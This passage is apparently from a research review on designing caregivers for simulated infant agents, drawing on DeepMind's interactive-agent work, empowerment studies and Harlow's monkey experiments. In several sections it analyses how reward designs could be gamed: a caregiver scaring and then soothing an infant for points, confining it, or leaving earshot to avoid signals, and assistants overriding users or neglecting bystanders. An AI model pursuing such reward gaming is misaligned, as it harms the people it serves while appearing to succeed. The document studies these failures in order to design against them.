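That makes cloning safe and lets it run with few resources, but it also means that when the trained network does act, a small mistake can put it in a situation that no recording covers, where it is likely to make another. If it errs with probability ε at each step of an episode T steps long, the damage can grow in proportion to εT², rather than εT as it would if each mistake affected only one step. The average Playroom episode has about 1,660 steps, so the difference could be large. Vaculinova and Hoffmann's actor never dropped the doll, so a caregiver cloned from her recordings would have no example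 of what to do after dropping the baby.

DeepMind added an adversarial step to deal with this. A second network, the discriminator, watches short clips and estimates the probability D that a clip came from a human player. The agent's reward is

r = − ln(1 − D)

A clip that the discriminator rates 10% likely to be human gets a reward of about 0.11, and one rated 90% likely gets 2.3. The discriminator keeps training too, so the agent has to become steadily more lifelike to keep getting rewards. Because the agent now acts in the room, it practises returning to situations where people would normally be. The discriminator can also learn useless distinctions, such as the exact colour of a patch of pixels in one recording. The researchers therefore cropped, rotated and skewed its images at random to make such details unreliable.

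In a small test of these methods, an agent had to put a named object on a bed. The agent trained only on the adversarial reward learned nothing, even with additional training tasks. The agent trained only by cloning put objects on the bed apparently at random. Combining the two methods worked much better, so the adversarial step seems to improve an existing skill more than it creates one.

For the full Playroom, DeepMind used interactive training. A setter agent receives a random prompt, looks around and types a request, and a solver agent tries to carry it out while the discriminator scores the solver. Separate networks do the human partner's jobs of asking and judging. At first the setter's requests were often impossible, so in half of these episodes the simulator recreated a recorded room and replayed the human setter instead.

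People then judged from videos whether the agents had succeeded. The table also includes an automatic measure of how often the coloured objects the setter mentioned were in the room.

| Training | Solver succeeded | Setter and solver both succeeded | Setter's objects were in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| With additional training tasks | 37% | 24% | 66% |
| With interactive training as well | 47% | 34% | 69% |
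| With replayed human setters as well | 57% | 40% | 69% |

The additional tasks were to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode, and to recognise which coloured objects were in view. Human players succeeded more than 90% of the time in either role. With live human setters, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time.

Interactive training clearly helped the solver. The setter improved almost entirely because of the additional tasks, as expected, since the discriminator never rewarded the setter.

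The setter is the closer of the two roles to a caregiver, and the evidence about it is weaker than the table suggests. An agent trained without vision succeeded as a solver only 2% of the time but still gave acceptable instructions 18% of the time, because many reasonable requests don't require looking at anything. The researchers judged each setter in a room with a partner that did nothing. They did not test setters with live people, because in all but one task the solver's behaviour made little difference to whether the setter had done its job. A setter that ignored its partner completely would have scored just as well. DeepMind showed that imitation can produce varied and mostly sensible requests, but did not measure responsiveness, which matters most in a caregiver.

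Imitation also copies people's faults. The researchers list misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention among the things their agents learned from. Some of these faults could be useful in a caregiver. If Watson is right that babies prefer a partner who sometimes misses a signal, a cloned caregiver would miss some without anyone programming it to. But it would also reproduce any impatience or boredom the recorded adults showed.

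Copying people more closely doesn't always make a better agent. The interactively trained agents did better at the tasks than the cloned ones, although they were worse at predicting what people did in recordings held out from training.

MIA, which DeepMind described the next year in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, did about three quarters as well as human solvers without any of these methods. It learned by cloning and one additional task, matching images to language. When trained on the earlier Playroom recordings, the new design beat the earlier cloned agent by 20% on average in automatic tests. The researchers left the training of setters for later. They pointed out that agents that play against themselves usually have symmetrical roles and a score to win, and that the Playhouse has neither. A home with a parent and a baby also lacks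 both.

### Learning from people's judgements

Cloning had made the agents good enough for human judgement to be useful. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues (2022) asked people to watch recorded episodes and mark the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. They collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 14 per episode.

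A network then learned a utility U, a number for how well an episode has gone so far. If all the marks between two moments are positive, training pushes U higher at the later moment, and if they are all negative, it pushes U lower. With no marks in between, it keeps U roughly level. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Raters compare moments within one episode, so they don't have to compare two different conversations in two different houses. Over an episode, the changes in utility add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, so a caregiver trained this way would gain nothing by making things worse and then repairing them. With the discount of 0.96 that DeepMind used, lowering utility by 1 and restoring it at the next step earns −1 + 0.96 = −0.04.

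The agents kept imitating the human recordings while they learned from this reward. In live sessions with people, they succeeded 89% of the time, which was 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). They also finished faster than agents trained by cloning alone.

DeepMind also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on automatic tests of those tasks but badly on requests collected from real people. A caregiver trained on a few scripted rewards, such as one point for each feed, would probably have a similar problem.

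In some of the recorded episodes, a second person watched the agent, took control when it was failing, finished the job and handed control back. These recordings include examples of how to recover from the agent's own mistakes, which ordinary cloning lacks. A person could similarly take over from a caregiver agent whenever it was about to lose its grip on the baby.

Judgement from video has a weakness that would be worse with infants. The researchers warn that raters find it easiest to judge what happens from moment to moment, so an agent may avoid any step that looks like a setback, even when it is the only way to reach a longer-term goal. Raters would probably mark down a parent who lets a baby struggle with a ball for a minute before helping, and reward one who steps in at the first whimper.

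The judge also has to evaluate infants' behavior accurately. In the 2020 project, DeepMind trained a network on people's judgments of human players' episodes, then used it to judge agents. Averaged over successes and failures, so that guessing would score 50%, the network's accuracy was 82% on human players and 62% on the best agent. A network trained on competent adults would probably do even worse on a baby that cannot walk.

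### Paying the caregiver for the infant's comfort

Skipping human examples altogether is tempting, because nobody has hundreds of thousands of recordings of parents and infants in a simulator. The obvious reward is the infant's calm. Let d be 1 when the infant is distressed and 0 when it is happy:

r = − d

In the row of ten cells built by Zhou and colleagues, the infant's chance of meeting a hazard in cell 0 is only about 2% per step. If the caregiver could keep the infant in cell 0 and comforted it whenever a hazard struck, the infant would be happy almost 98% of the time. Judged by the infant's happiness alone, this caregiver would be close to perfect, but the infant would collect only about 2% of the top exploration reward and learn nothing about the rest of the world.

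Rewarding the act of comforting is worse. A caregiver that earned a point each time it soothed a distressed infant could earn 250 points in a 500-step episode by frightening and soothing the infant on alternate steps. It would earn about 11 if it left the infant undisturbed in cell 0. The change-in-utility reward removes this incentive but does not address the confinement.

### Paying for learning

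A caregiver could instead earn the infant's learning progress, the same fall in prediction error that Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot earned for itself.

This caregiver has a reason to open the gate, because an infant that stays in one place soon predicts everything there and the reward stops. But if the designer counts only improvements and treats any worsening as zero, the caregiver could teach a game until the infant's error fell from 0.40 to 0.25, distract the infant until it forgot, and teach the same game again, earning 0.15 each time. If worsening counts against the caregiver, this cycle earns nothing overall.

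A caregiver rewarded for the infant's learning progress would tend to choose whatever the infant learns fastest, even if the infant was distressed. It would also need direct access to the infant's prediction errors, which no parent has. If it could only observe the infant's behaviour, it would have to guess them.

### Paying for the infant's options

Comfort and learning both require the designer to decide what is good for the infant. Another approach is to increase what the infant is able to do and leave the choice to the infant. The usual measure is empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence where it ends up:

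E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the situation at the end, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If nothing is random, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach in T steps. An infant shut in a space the size of its body has zero bits of empowerment. If opening a gate lets it reach eight different places, it has three. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *AvE* that opening a door too narrow for the person adds nothing, and neither does opening a second door to the same place.

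Their assistant receives

r = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. In Du and colleagues' first experiment, heavy blocks trap a simulated person who wants to reach a particular square on a grid. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which square the person wants to reach. They compared the empowerment assistant with one that guesses the goal from the person's movements. With the person trapped in the middle, the empowerment assistant succeeded in all 100 trials. The guessing assistant also succeeded every time when it had only two candidate goals and one was right, but only half the time when every square was a candidate. In the failures, it had put a block on the true goal, and the person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no more clues.

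The empowerment assistant took longer, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.6 for the guessing assistant under ideal conditions. This seems a good trade for a caregiver, because young infants cannot say what they want and often don't want anything definite yet.

Twenty people tested the idea in a computer game, landing a spacecraft with help from a software co-pilot. Computing empowerment exactly was too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the end points were spread. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary co-pilot and 50 with one rewarded for the player's empowerment. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary co-pilot and 33% with the other. They said the empowerment co-pilot made parts of the game easier, but after a correction for the number of survey questions, there was no reliable difference in how much control they felt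 they had.

The researchers tried values of the weight c from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the co-pilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground. Similarly, a caregiver trained with too high a weight would never let the infant settle on anything, since each choice rules out others.

Empowerment also ignores danger. If only positions count, an infant in cell 0 of Zhou and colleagues' row can reach four cells in three steps, and an infant in cell 5 can reach seven. A caregiver rewarded for the infant's options would favor keeping the infant in cell 5, where a hazard strikes more than a quarter of the time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative from Franzmeyer and colleagues that counts the choices open to the other agent and is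 easier to compute because it uses only that agent's states. It would presumably ignore danger too.

Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment and measured the effect on a bystander. They placed all three in 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had moved at random.

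Sometimes the assistant harmed the bystander just by neglecting it. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed anything from that corner. A caregiver devoted to one infant might treat a sibling the same way. Assistants that guessed the user's goal did more harm, especially when they could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. With that ability, they disempowered it in 96% of layouts. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise.

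In a preliminary test, rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment prevented much of the harm to the bystander. In 106 layouts where an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, the bystander gained in 52% and was not significantly affected in the others. The user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues weighted both parties equally but say that no correct weighting exists.

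They also used a slightly different measure, which uses the user's actual actions instead of maximising over possible ones. That measure can never exceed the variety in the user's actions, so an infant that sits quietly scores zero however many options it has. A caregiver trained on it could be rewarded for keeping the infant from resting.

### Coupling two bodies

The caregiver may also have needs of its own. If both agents have an energy level that runs down, the designer can make the infant's hunger count as part of the caregiver's. Let each agent's drive be the square of its energy deficit, and let κ set the strength of the connection:

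r = fall in caregiver's drive + κ · fall in infant's drive

Suppose a piece of food reduces a deficit by 0.3, the caregiver's deficit is 0.5 and the infant's is 0.8. If the caregiver eats, its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.04, a gain of 0.21. If it feeds the infant, the infant's drive falls from 0.64 to 0.25, which gives the caregiver a gain of 0.39κ. The caregiver therefore feeds the infant when κ is above about 0.54. If the infant's deficit were only 0.4, the caregiver would feed it only if κ were above 1.4.

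With a moderate connection strength κ, the caregiver therefore feeds the infant when the infant is the hungrier of the two, without a written rule. This is an attractive way to get responsiveness, and the caregiver's own needs would make it imperfect in a natural way. κ has to be set carefully, because a caregiver with a low κ neglects the infant whenever food is short, and one with a very high κ starves and then cannot feed the infant.

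The caregiver's behavior also depends on how it detects the infant's hunger. If it relies only on what it sees and hears, it can increase its reward by walking out of earshot instead of feeding the infant. Giving it direct access to the infant's energy level prevents this, but then it doesn't need to pay attention to crying, and the infant would have little reason to learn to signal.

A caregiver that pursues any one of these rewards hard enough has a reason to control the infant in unpleasant ways. A reasonable compromise is to begin with imitation and add a reward with a small weight. Both parts have some support. DeepMind's best agents kept imitating people while they learned from reward, and Du and colleagues found that a small amount of empowerment helped more than a large amount.

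### When infant and caregiver learn together

A hand-scripted caregiver never changes, so only the infant adapts. If the caregiver also learns, the two can adapt to each other and may settle on ways of interacting that make no sense to anyone else.

Suppose an infant agent has four needs and four gestures, and the caregiver has to work out which gesture goes with which need. There are 24 equally good ways to pair them, and the two learners will settle on one by chance. If the infant is then paired with a caregiver from another training run, which has settled on its own code, on average only one of the four gestures will still work, and in 9 of the 24 cases none will. Both original pairs had perfect training scores, so the experimenter has to swap partners to detect the problem.

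DeepMind's methods mostly prevent such private conventions. In the 2020 project, both roles kept learning from human recordings, which tied the setter's words to ordinary English. The 2022 project trained most of its agents with recordings of human setters, which could not adapt to the agents. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained setters by cloning, stopped their learning, and then trained solvers with them.

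In live sessions, people found these solvers as good as the ones trained with replayed humans. The solvers did significantly worse on 162 scenarios taken from sessions in which people had been trying to challenge the agent, but there was no difference on an easier set. The researchers say that a useful setter has to make requests that are coherent, possible and varied, and the cloned setters may have lacked variety. An infant agent trained with a cloned caregiver might similarly cope with most people but struggle with those who behave unusually.

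Another remedy is to train the infant with many caregivers. They could come from separate training runs, or be copies of one caregiver saved at different stages, so that some are clumsy. If the infant cannot know in advance which code a caregiver uses, it does best by trying gestures and watching what happens. With four gestures, it finds the right one for its first need after 2.5 tries on average. An infant with a single familiar caregiver needs only one try, but trying gestures also works with unfamiliar caregivers, as long as they respond.

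Whether private conventions are a fault depends on the experiment. A real baby and its mother have plenty of them, and the baby has reason to prefer her partly because she understands noises nobody else does. An infant agent trained to do equally well with everyone may have no reason to prefer anyone. An experimenter studying attachment would probably want one or two regular caregivers who learn along with the infant, and strangers only for testing.

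### Does each generation drift further from people?

If a trained caregiver can raise an infant agent, the grown infant could raise the next one, and so on. Some AI safety researchers think this is a pointless way to try to produce machines with decent motives. They argue that if the first caregiver really is humane, the problem is already solved, and that if it is only roughly humane, its pupil will inherit its errors and add more, so each generation will be further from human values than the last.

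A little arithmetic helps to show when that happens. Let x be a caregiver's distance from the behaviour its designers wanted, w the share of that distance its pupil inherits, and b a new error that each upbringing adds in the same direction:

x(next) = w · x + b

If w is 1, pupils inherit everything from their caregivers and the objection is right, because the error is 10b after ten generations and keeps growing. If w is 0.9, the error reaches about 6.5b after ten generations and levels off at 10b. If w is 0.5, it never exceeds 2b.

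Errors need not accumulate from one generation of caregivers to the next, because in the proposal that combines social drives with a suitable upbringing, the designer writes the drives afresh for every infant and the caregiver shapes only part of the result. But w, the strength of the caregiver's influence, also measures how much good a caregiver can do. If w is small, errors die out quickly, and so do the benefits of a careful upbringing.

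A better reply is to avoid the chain by training every caregiver from the same human recordings, so that each infant is only one step removed from people. Some enthusiasts suggest cloning players of cooperative online games, or children playing team sports at school, because they think such recordings contain a lot of ordinary fairness, but this probably wouldn't be as simple as it sounds. Human judges can also check each round of training. For a tower-building task in its 2022 study, DeepMind collected 55,000 episodes with people, used their marks to train a better agent, then collected 66,000 more and trained again. The agent improved in each round and scored higher than human players after the second. But this was only two rounds, and it is much easier to judge from a video whether a tower is standing than whether a caregiver is kind.

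The first half of the objection also assumes that a caregiver must be humane in every situation. It may only have to behave well in a nursery, where the designers control what can happen and can watch all of it. A cloned caregiver that would be hopeless, or even dangerous, with power over adults could still be patient with an infant agent that wants a ball. That may be enough if the infant learns habits from what the caregiver does. But an infant that learns to predict the caregiver may also learn about its motives, including those that never affected its behaviour in the nursery.

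## What does each kind cost, and can it keep pace with the learner?

Caregivers as different as a script and a person are easiest to compare by the hours of care an experiment needs. In their main comparison, Doyle and colleagues trained each infant for 20 million steps at ten steps per simulated second, or about 556 hours. They tested five intrinsic rewards with three infants each, for a total of about 8,300 hours. Their second experiment tested six levels of caregiver attention with three infants each and trained each infant for half as many steps, which adds another 5,000 hours.

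A person playing the caregiver would have had to sit through all 13,300 hours, or almost seven years of full-time work. Much of it would have been dull, because in the main comparison the curious infants set off a game in only 61% of episodes on average, and in the rest the caregiver just stood and watched.

DeepMind's recordings show that a large company can buy this much human time. Each episode in the Playhouse dataset had two players, so its roughly 25,800 hours of play took about 51,700 hours of people's time. The smaller Playroom dataset took about 18,700. According to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), the whole project collected more than 25 years (219,000 hours) of real-time interaction with hundreds of participants. Live care for all of Doyle and colleagues' infants would have taken about a quarter of the human time in the Playhouse data. A university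 laboratory probably couldn't afford that, and it would get less for its money than DeepMind did, because recordings can train any number of later agents while an hour of live care goes to one infant.

Smaller worlds can be even more expensive to staff. Zhou and colleagues' first experiment had 270 simulated infants, each living for 5 million steps in a world of ten cells arranged in a line. A person who spent one second on each step would need 375,000 hours, or about 43 years without a break.

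### Reaction time

Human operators also take time to react, and the infant waits longer in simulated time as the simulator speeds up. Suppose an operator takes half a second to respond to a cry. At normal speed, the infant in Doyle and colleagues' room waits five steps. If the simulator runs ten times faster than real time, the infant waits five simulated seconds. At 1,000 times real time, it waits 500 simulated seconds, or two and a half episodes.

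If a human caregiver can't keep pace with the learner, the experimenter can pause the simulation until the person has acted. Howard and Messum's babbling program did this, making a sound only when the adult pressed a key. The pause doesn't affect the simulated infant, but it still takes up the operator's time.

The simulator can also limit training speed. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes training agents in commercial video games. These games keep running while the agent chooses its next action, and each copy needs a graphics processor, so the researchers could not run hundreds or thousands of copies at once. A scripted caregiver in such a world would lose much of its speed advantage over a person. Doyle and colleagues' infants receive a short list of positions and velocities instead of images, which takes much less computation.

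### The speed argument

Some AI safety researchers who want to give machines human-like social drives think that raising such a machine in a loving human family would probably work, but doubt it would be practical because the machine could learn too fast. Silicon chips switch roughly 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if a brain-like program were 10,000 times worse than a brain at running work in parallel, it could still learn 1,000 times faster than a person. Twenty years of experience would then take about a week.

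Live conversation cannot speed up in the same way. If f is the share of the experience that needs a live person and s is how much faster than real time the rest can run, the whole upbringing speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

With s at 1,000, the factor is about 91 if 1% of the experience is live and about 10 if 10% is live. If the 20-year upbringing includes 5,000 hours with people, less than 3% of the total, it would take about 31 weeks instead of one, even with people working in shifts around the clock.

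The developers will probably need several attempts, and each one repeats the delay. A rival team that decides, rightly or wrongly, that its machine doesn't need live interaction will finish long before a careful team. The researchers who make this argument therefore want to cut live interaction as far as they can without damaging the machine's motives.

The factor of 1,000 is uncertain and could be much lower or higher. If it is 10, the same 5,000 hours with people lengthen the upbringing by only about a quarter.

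They also point out that copies of the machine could talk to different people at the same time and then merge what they had learned. With 100 copies, 5,000 hours of conversation would take 50 hours, though the wage bill would stay the same. The copies might learn a little less than one machine having the same conversations one after another, but perhaps not much less if the topics differed.

Merging seems better suited to knowledge than to attachment. A child trusts its mother on the thirtieth day partly because of the previous 29. One person could not look after all the copies, so the merged machine would have spent about two days with each of 100 people, and it is unclear whom it would run to when distressed.

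The argument is about future machines. Present infant agents can already run through experience quickly, but they need a great deal of it, such as 556 hours for a room with two balls. A more efficient learner might need far less time with a caregiver, which would weaken the argument even if the hardware were very fast.

### Could the infant watch instead?

One proposed solution is to let the machine learn mostly by watching people on video. Video can play faster than real time, and people can label it in advance, for example by marking which characters deserve admiration. The viewer can also be active, choosing what to attend to, guessing what someone will do next and practising it later. Supporters add that in most cultures adults rarely teach children by explicit instruction, so children must learn a lot by watching. That is a reasonable point about teaching, but adults also interact with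 children without explicitly teaching them, as when a parent picks up a crying baby.

The best-known evidence against watching comes from the Mandarin sessions that Terrace and colleagues describe. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) gave American nine-month-olds 12 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Native speakers read to the babies, played with toys, made eye contact and used the babies' names. The babies heard about 33,000 Mandarin syllables on average.

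Kuhl's team then trained the babies to turn their heads when a repeated sound changed, and tested them on two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. The 10 babies who completed the Mandarin sessions and the test scored 65.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The 11 who had heard English in their sessions scored 56.7%. The Mandarin group did as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives. Babies who waited longer for the test, up to 12 days, did no worse. Babies who got the material on DVD showed no measurable learning.

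These groups are small, but the result also helps in estimating caregiver time. Five hours of live interaction was enough, and each speaker could entertain up to three babies at once. But the babies had already had nine months of ordinary care, which an infant agent would also need.

Recordings work for some kinds of learning. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes babies of eight to ten months who regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. Twelve-month-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home. But infants who watched educational videos in their own language learned the featured words only if a parent joined in. Kuhl's "social gating" theory holds that babies need a live social setting to learn foreign speech sounds. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual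 Narrowing* compares the face result with this theory and suggests that babies may not need a live social setting for faces.

The babies' limits do not carry over directly to machines. Speech-recognition programs learn from recordings to tell consonants apart, and DeepMind's MIA learned to fetch and tidy from recordings alone. The Mandarin result matters most to researchers who want their infant agent to learn as babies do, and less to those who only want a machine to know how people treat each other.

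An infant agent can learn from video that mothers come when babies cry, but it has to cry to find out whether its own caregiver will come. Attachment depends on expectations of this kind. The caregiver doesn't have to be a person, though, and the Mandarin result doesn't show that it does. A scripted or trained caregiver reacts to the infant and runs at the speed of the computer. The speed argument is therefore a strong objection to human caregivers but not to interactive upbringing in general.

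### Costs that the hours leave out

A script costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to write it. If a programmer spent 500 hours writing and testing a caregiver for Doyle and colleagues' two experiments, that would be a little over two minutes of work for each hour of care. The work grows with the number of situations the script has to cover, as SEDRo's designers found.

Training a caregiver requires data. He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) argue in *PLAICraft* that a lack of large datasets of people interacting in real time has held back the training of human-like agents. To help fill this gap, they recorded people playing the building game Minecraft together, with their speech, video and key presses aligned in time. The players were not looking after babies, so training a caregiver would still require recordings of caregiving.

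Human judgement adds a recurring expense. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such judgements as "expensive, dynamic, and *local*". A network trained on people's ratings gives useful scores only for behaviour similar to what they rated, so developers have to collect more ratings as the agent changes. The infant changes too, and ratings of how well a caregiver handles a newborn would be little help in judging how it should handle a toddler.

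According to DeepMind's website, two rounds of ratings and further training raised its tower-building agents' success rate from 28% to 72%. People succeeded 61% of the time. If the 121,000 episodes used in those rounds lasted the usual five minutes, they add up to about 10,000 hours for a single skill.

The trained caregiver also has to run at every step alongside the infant, and it may need a larger network than the infant does. DeepMind's standard agent had 71 million parameters, and a version with 165 million did better.

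Some drawbacks of human operators are harder to quantify. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* notes that giving feedback to an agent can be tedious as well as expensive. A tired operator also changes the experiment. If operators in Doyle and colleagues' second experiment overlooked one point in 20, the 99% setting would be about 94%, and the 95% setting about 90%. Two operators would also overlook different things. The adults in Howard and Messum's study differed widely in how often they replied, without being asked to vary.

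One operator could look after several infants, but their needs would sometimes overlap. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports an average "idling proportion" of 0.69 for the Playhouse. If infants also needed their caregiver only 31% of the time, and at unrelated moments, an operator would face competing demands about 10% of the time with two infants and 23% with three. Some crying would then go unanswered because the operator was busy with another infant, whatever the experiment's design.

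A study of attachment needs neglectful and punishing caregivers as well as kind ones, so human operators would have to spend hundreds of hours ignoring or frightening a character that behaves like a baby. Most people would find this unpleasant even if they were sure that the program felt nothing, and some would probably relent, which would make the data less reliable. A script seems clearly preferable, at least for the harsh conditions.

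### Mixing caregivers

Since each kind of caregiver saves a different resource, an obvious plan is to start with a script, move to a trained caregiver and finish with a person. Suppose the three supply 90%, 9% and 1% of an infant's 556 hours. The human share is 5.6 hours per infant, or 83 hours for all 15 in the main comparison. If the simulator runs the rest at 100 times real time, raising one infant takes about 11 hours. The final 1% takes about half of that time, as expected from the speed argument, but 11 hours is bearable.

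DeepMind also began with a cheaper stage, but it brought in live people before training ended. Its solvers first imitated recordings, then took requests from people in live sessions, and ratings of those sessions guided their later training. DeepMind says that without the imitation stage its agents moved randomly, talked nonsense and were almost impossible to interact with. It also says that reinforcement learning during live sessions with people is difficult because most existing algorithms are too unstable and need too much data.

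Using human caregivers only at the end of training may not suit an infant agent, because by then it has spent 99% of its training learning what the earlier caregivers responded to. In Doyle and colleagues' room, it would hold out an arm for half a second and wait, having largely stopped reaching, turning its head or doing anything else a person might have noticed. The adults who looked after Howard and Messum's babbling program had more influence because they came early, when their replies determined which sounds the program kept.

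Spreading the human hours throughout training would probably be better. One per cent of 10,000 episodes is 100 episodes, and there is some evidence that sparse help can be enough. The scripted partner in *Help Me Explore* took part in only 0.2% of episodes, which in Doyle and colleagues' room would be 20 episodes, or a little over an hour. However, unlike a person, that partner knew everything there was to learn.

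People could also step in only when something goes wrong. The second player in some of DeepMind's recordings acted only at such moments, which the researchers later used to find hard cases for testing. This saved no time, because somebody still had to watch throughout. An operator would spend less time if the script paused the simulation and called them whenever the infant did something it had no rule for. If calls took up 2% of each infant's life, the 15 infants would need about 170 hours of operator time in total. The script would also have to detect when its rules didn't cover the infant's behaviour, which is easy if the infant makes a new gesture and hard if it makes a familiar one for a new reason.

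Changing caregivers is riskier in a study of attachment than in a study of play. The infant either loses the character it knew or, if a person takes over that character from a script, sees it suddenly behave differently. An attachment study that switches caregivers would need a comparison group whose caregiver never changes, so that the experimenter could tell the effect of good human care from the effect of the switch.

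The table compares the pure forms. It takes "replayed" to mean a recording that plays regardless of what the infant does.

| Caregiver | People's hours | Limit on speed | Repeatability | Control of contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Writing and testing, which grow with the number of situations | Simulator | Exact, with the same random numbers | Set in the code |
| Trained | About 18,700 (Playroom) or 51,700 (Playhouse) to record play, plus any ratings | Simulator and the caregiver's own network | Exact once it stops learning, with the same random numbers | Measurable afterwards, hard to set in advance |
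| Human-operated | One for each hour of an infant's life, so 8,300 for Doyle and colleagues' main comparison | Real time for each infant | Poor, both between operators and over a long shift | Approximate, through instructions |
| Replayed | A recording session, which can be short | Simulator | Exact movements | Zero, apart from coincidences |

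## Do an artificial caregiver's quirks shape the attachment that forms?

Any caregiver that is practical to run for hundreds of hours has quirks, features that real caregivers lack and that its designer did not intend to teach. The caregiver in Zhou and colleagues' row of cells never leaves cell 0. The one in Doyle and colleagues' room stands and stares until the infant holds out an arm.

A caregiver's quirk could change whom or what the infant attaches to, how the infant behaves towards that figure, or how much it wants company at all. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, an infant attached to a wooden mother might still explore and seek comfort as other infants do. Animal experiments clearly show that infants can attach to an odd caregiver, but the evidence that oddities change an infant's behaviour is mixed. The evidence that they change how much an infant wants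 company comes mainly from neglected children, whose care differed from ordinary parenting in many ways at once.

### What the infant attaches to

*The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes the best-known experiment with artificial mothers. Harlow gave each of eight newborn macaque monkeys two motionless mothers, one made of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth and the other of bare wire mesh. Both gave off heat. The cloth mother supplied the milk for four of the infants, and the wire mother supplied it for the other four.

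All the infant monkeys preferred the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing, whichever mother fed them, and those that drank from the wire mother became less interested in her as they grew. This contradicted the view, held by most psychologists at the time, that babies love their mothers because mothers bring food. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) adds that when a mechanical teddy bear marched towards the infants beating a drum, they overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, even if the wire mother had fed them.

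Harlow's infant monkeys attached to a cloth mother that looked nothing like a monkey, but the details of her appearance still mattered. The first infant he raised this way was born a month early, before he had designed a face, so its mother's head was a plain wooden ball. After 180 days he moved the infant in with two cloth mothers that had painted faces. The infant turned both heads round to show the blank side, and did so again each time the experimenter turned them back. Later it took the heads off and rolled them into its cage. This is very direct evidence of a quirk's effect, but it comes from one animal.

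The cloth mother did not comfort Harlow's control infants, which had been raised with no mother of any kind. They were slightly more upset in a strange room with her than without her. Harlow thought her face frightened most monkeys that had not lived with her in their first 40 to 60 days.

Chicks need less from a caregiver. They imprint, meaning they learn what an object looks like from early exposure and afterwards prefer to be near it. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared chicks with machines raised in copies of the same chambers. The chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone between two display walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In later tests, with the object on one wall and nothing on the other, the chicks spent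 88% of their time beside the object (chance would be 50%). Every chick imprinted, and the least attached spent 72% of its time there.

The machines were learning agents that saw through a simulated camera and received only intrinsic rewards for novelty. Pak and colleagues raised 312 of them, using three reward methods. On average the agents spent 59% of their time beside the object, with averages of 67% for the best method and exactly 50% for the worst. Only 37% of the agents imprinted.

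A second test shows how a quirk of the "caregiver" can misdirect an attachment. Pak and colleagues showed the familiar object from a new angle on one wall and an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, from the familiar angle, on the other. The unfamiliar object was often the closer match pixel for pixel. Across the different views, 87% of the chicks recognised the familiar object, compared with 5% of the machines, while 21% of the machines preferred the unfamiliar one. The chicks had learned to recognise the object despite having had a very limited view of it, but many of the machines that learned anything had learned that view instead of the object.

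A simulated infant that sees its caregiver only from the front could make the same mistake, and run to a stranger who faces it instead of a caregiver who has turned away. This is inference, and it would apply only to infants that learn from images. Doyle and colleagues' infants receive a list of positions and velocities, so they could not make this mistake. The mistake may also be a fault of small networks. Pak and colleagues point out that similar vision systems can learn to recognise objects from new angles in these same environments.

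### How the infant behaves towards it

Harlow's cloth-covered wooden mother worked well as a secure base. He put four of the infants in an unfamiliar room full of objects for three minutes at a time, twice a week for eight weeks, with the cloth mother present at every other session. When it was there, the infants rushed to it and clung, then began to explore, returning to it between objects. When it was absent, they often froze, crouched and screamed. Its presence halved their distress scores. The wire mother had no such effect, even on infants that had fed from it.

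Harlow's cloth mother never responded to its infants, so it scores zero on the contingency formula for answering cries. It scores 1 for contact, because an infant gets contact by climbing onto it and gets none from across the room. Harlow judged that infants raised with the cloth mother drew as much security from it as two infants raised by their own mothers drew from theirs. He based this on observation and said that a proper experiment would follow the next year. The comparison suggests that a caregiver that is always available but never responsive can still produce the basic pattern of clinging and exploring.

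Infants introduced to the mothers late also came to prefer the cloth one. When the control infants were 250 days old, Harlow attached cubicles with both mothers to their cages. The infants screamed and tried to escape, and he thought at first that they had missed their chance to attach. The panic faded within 12 to 48 hours. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, roughly half as much as the infants that had lived with her from birth, and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. About two months later, the cloth mother's presence also halved their distress in the strange room. Unlike the infants raised with her, they did not rush to her and clutch her, but approached after a period of disturbed behaviour or exploring.

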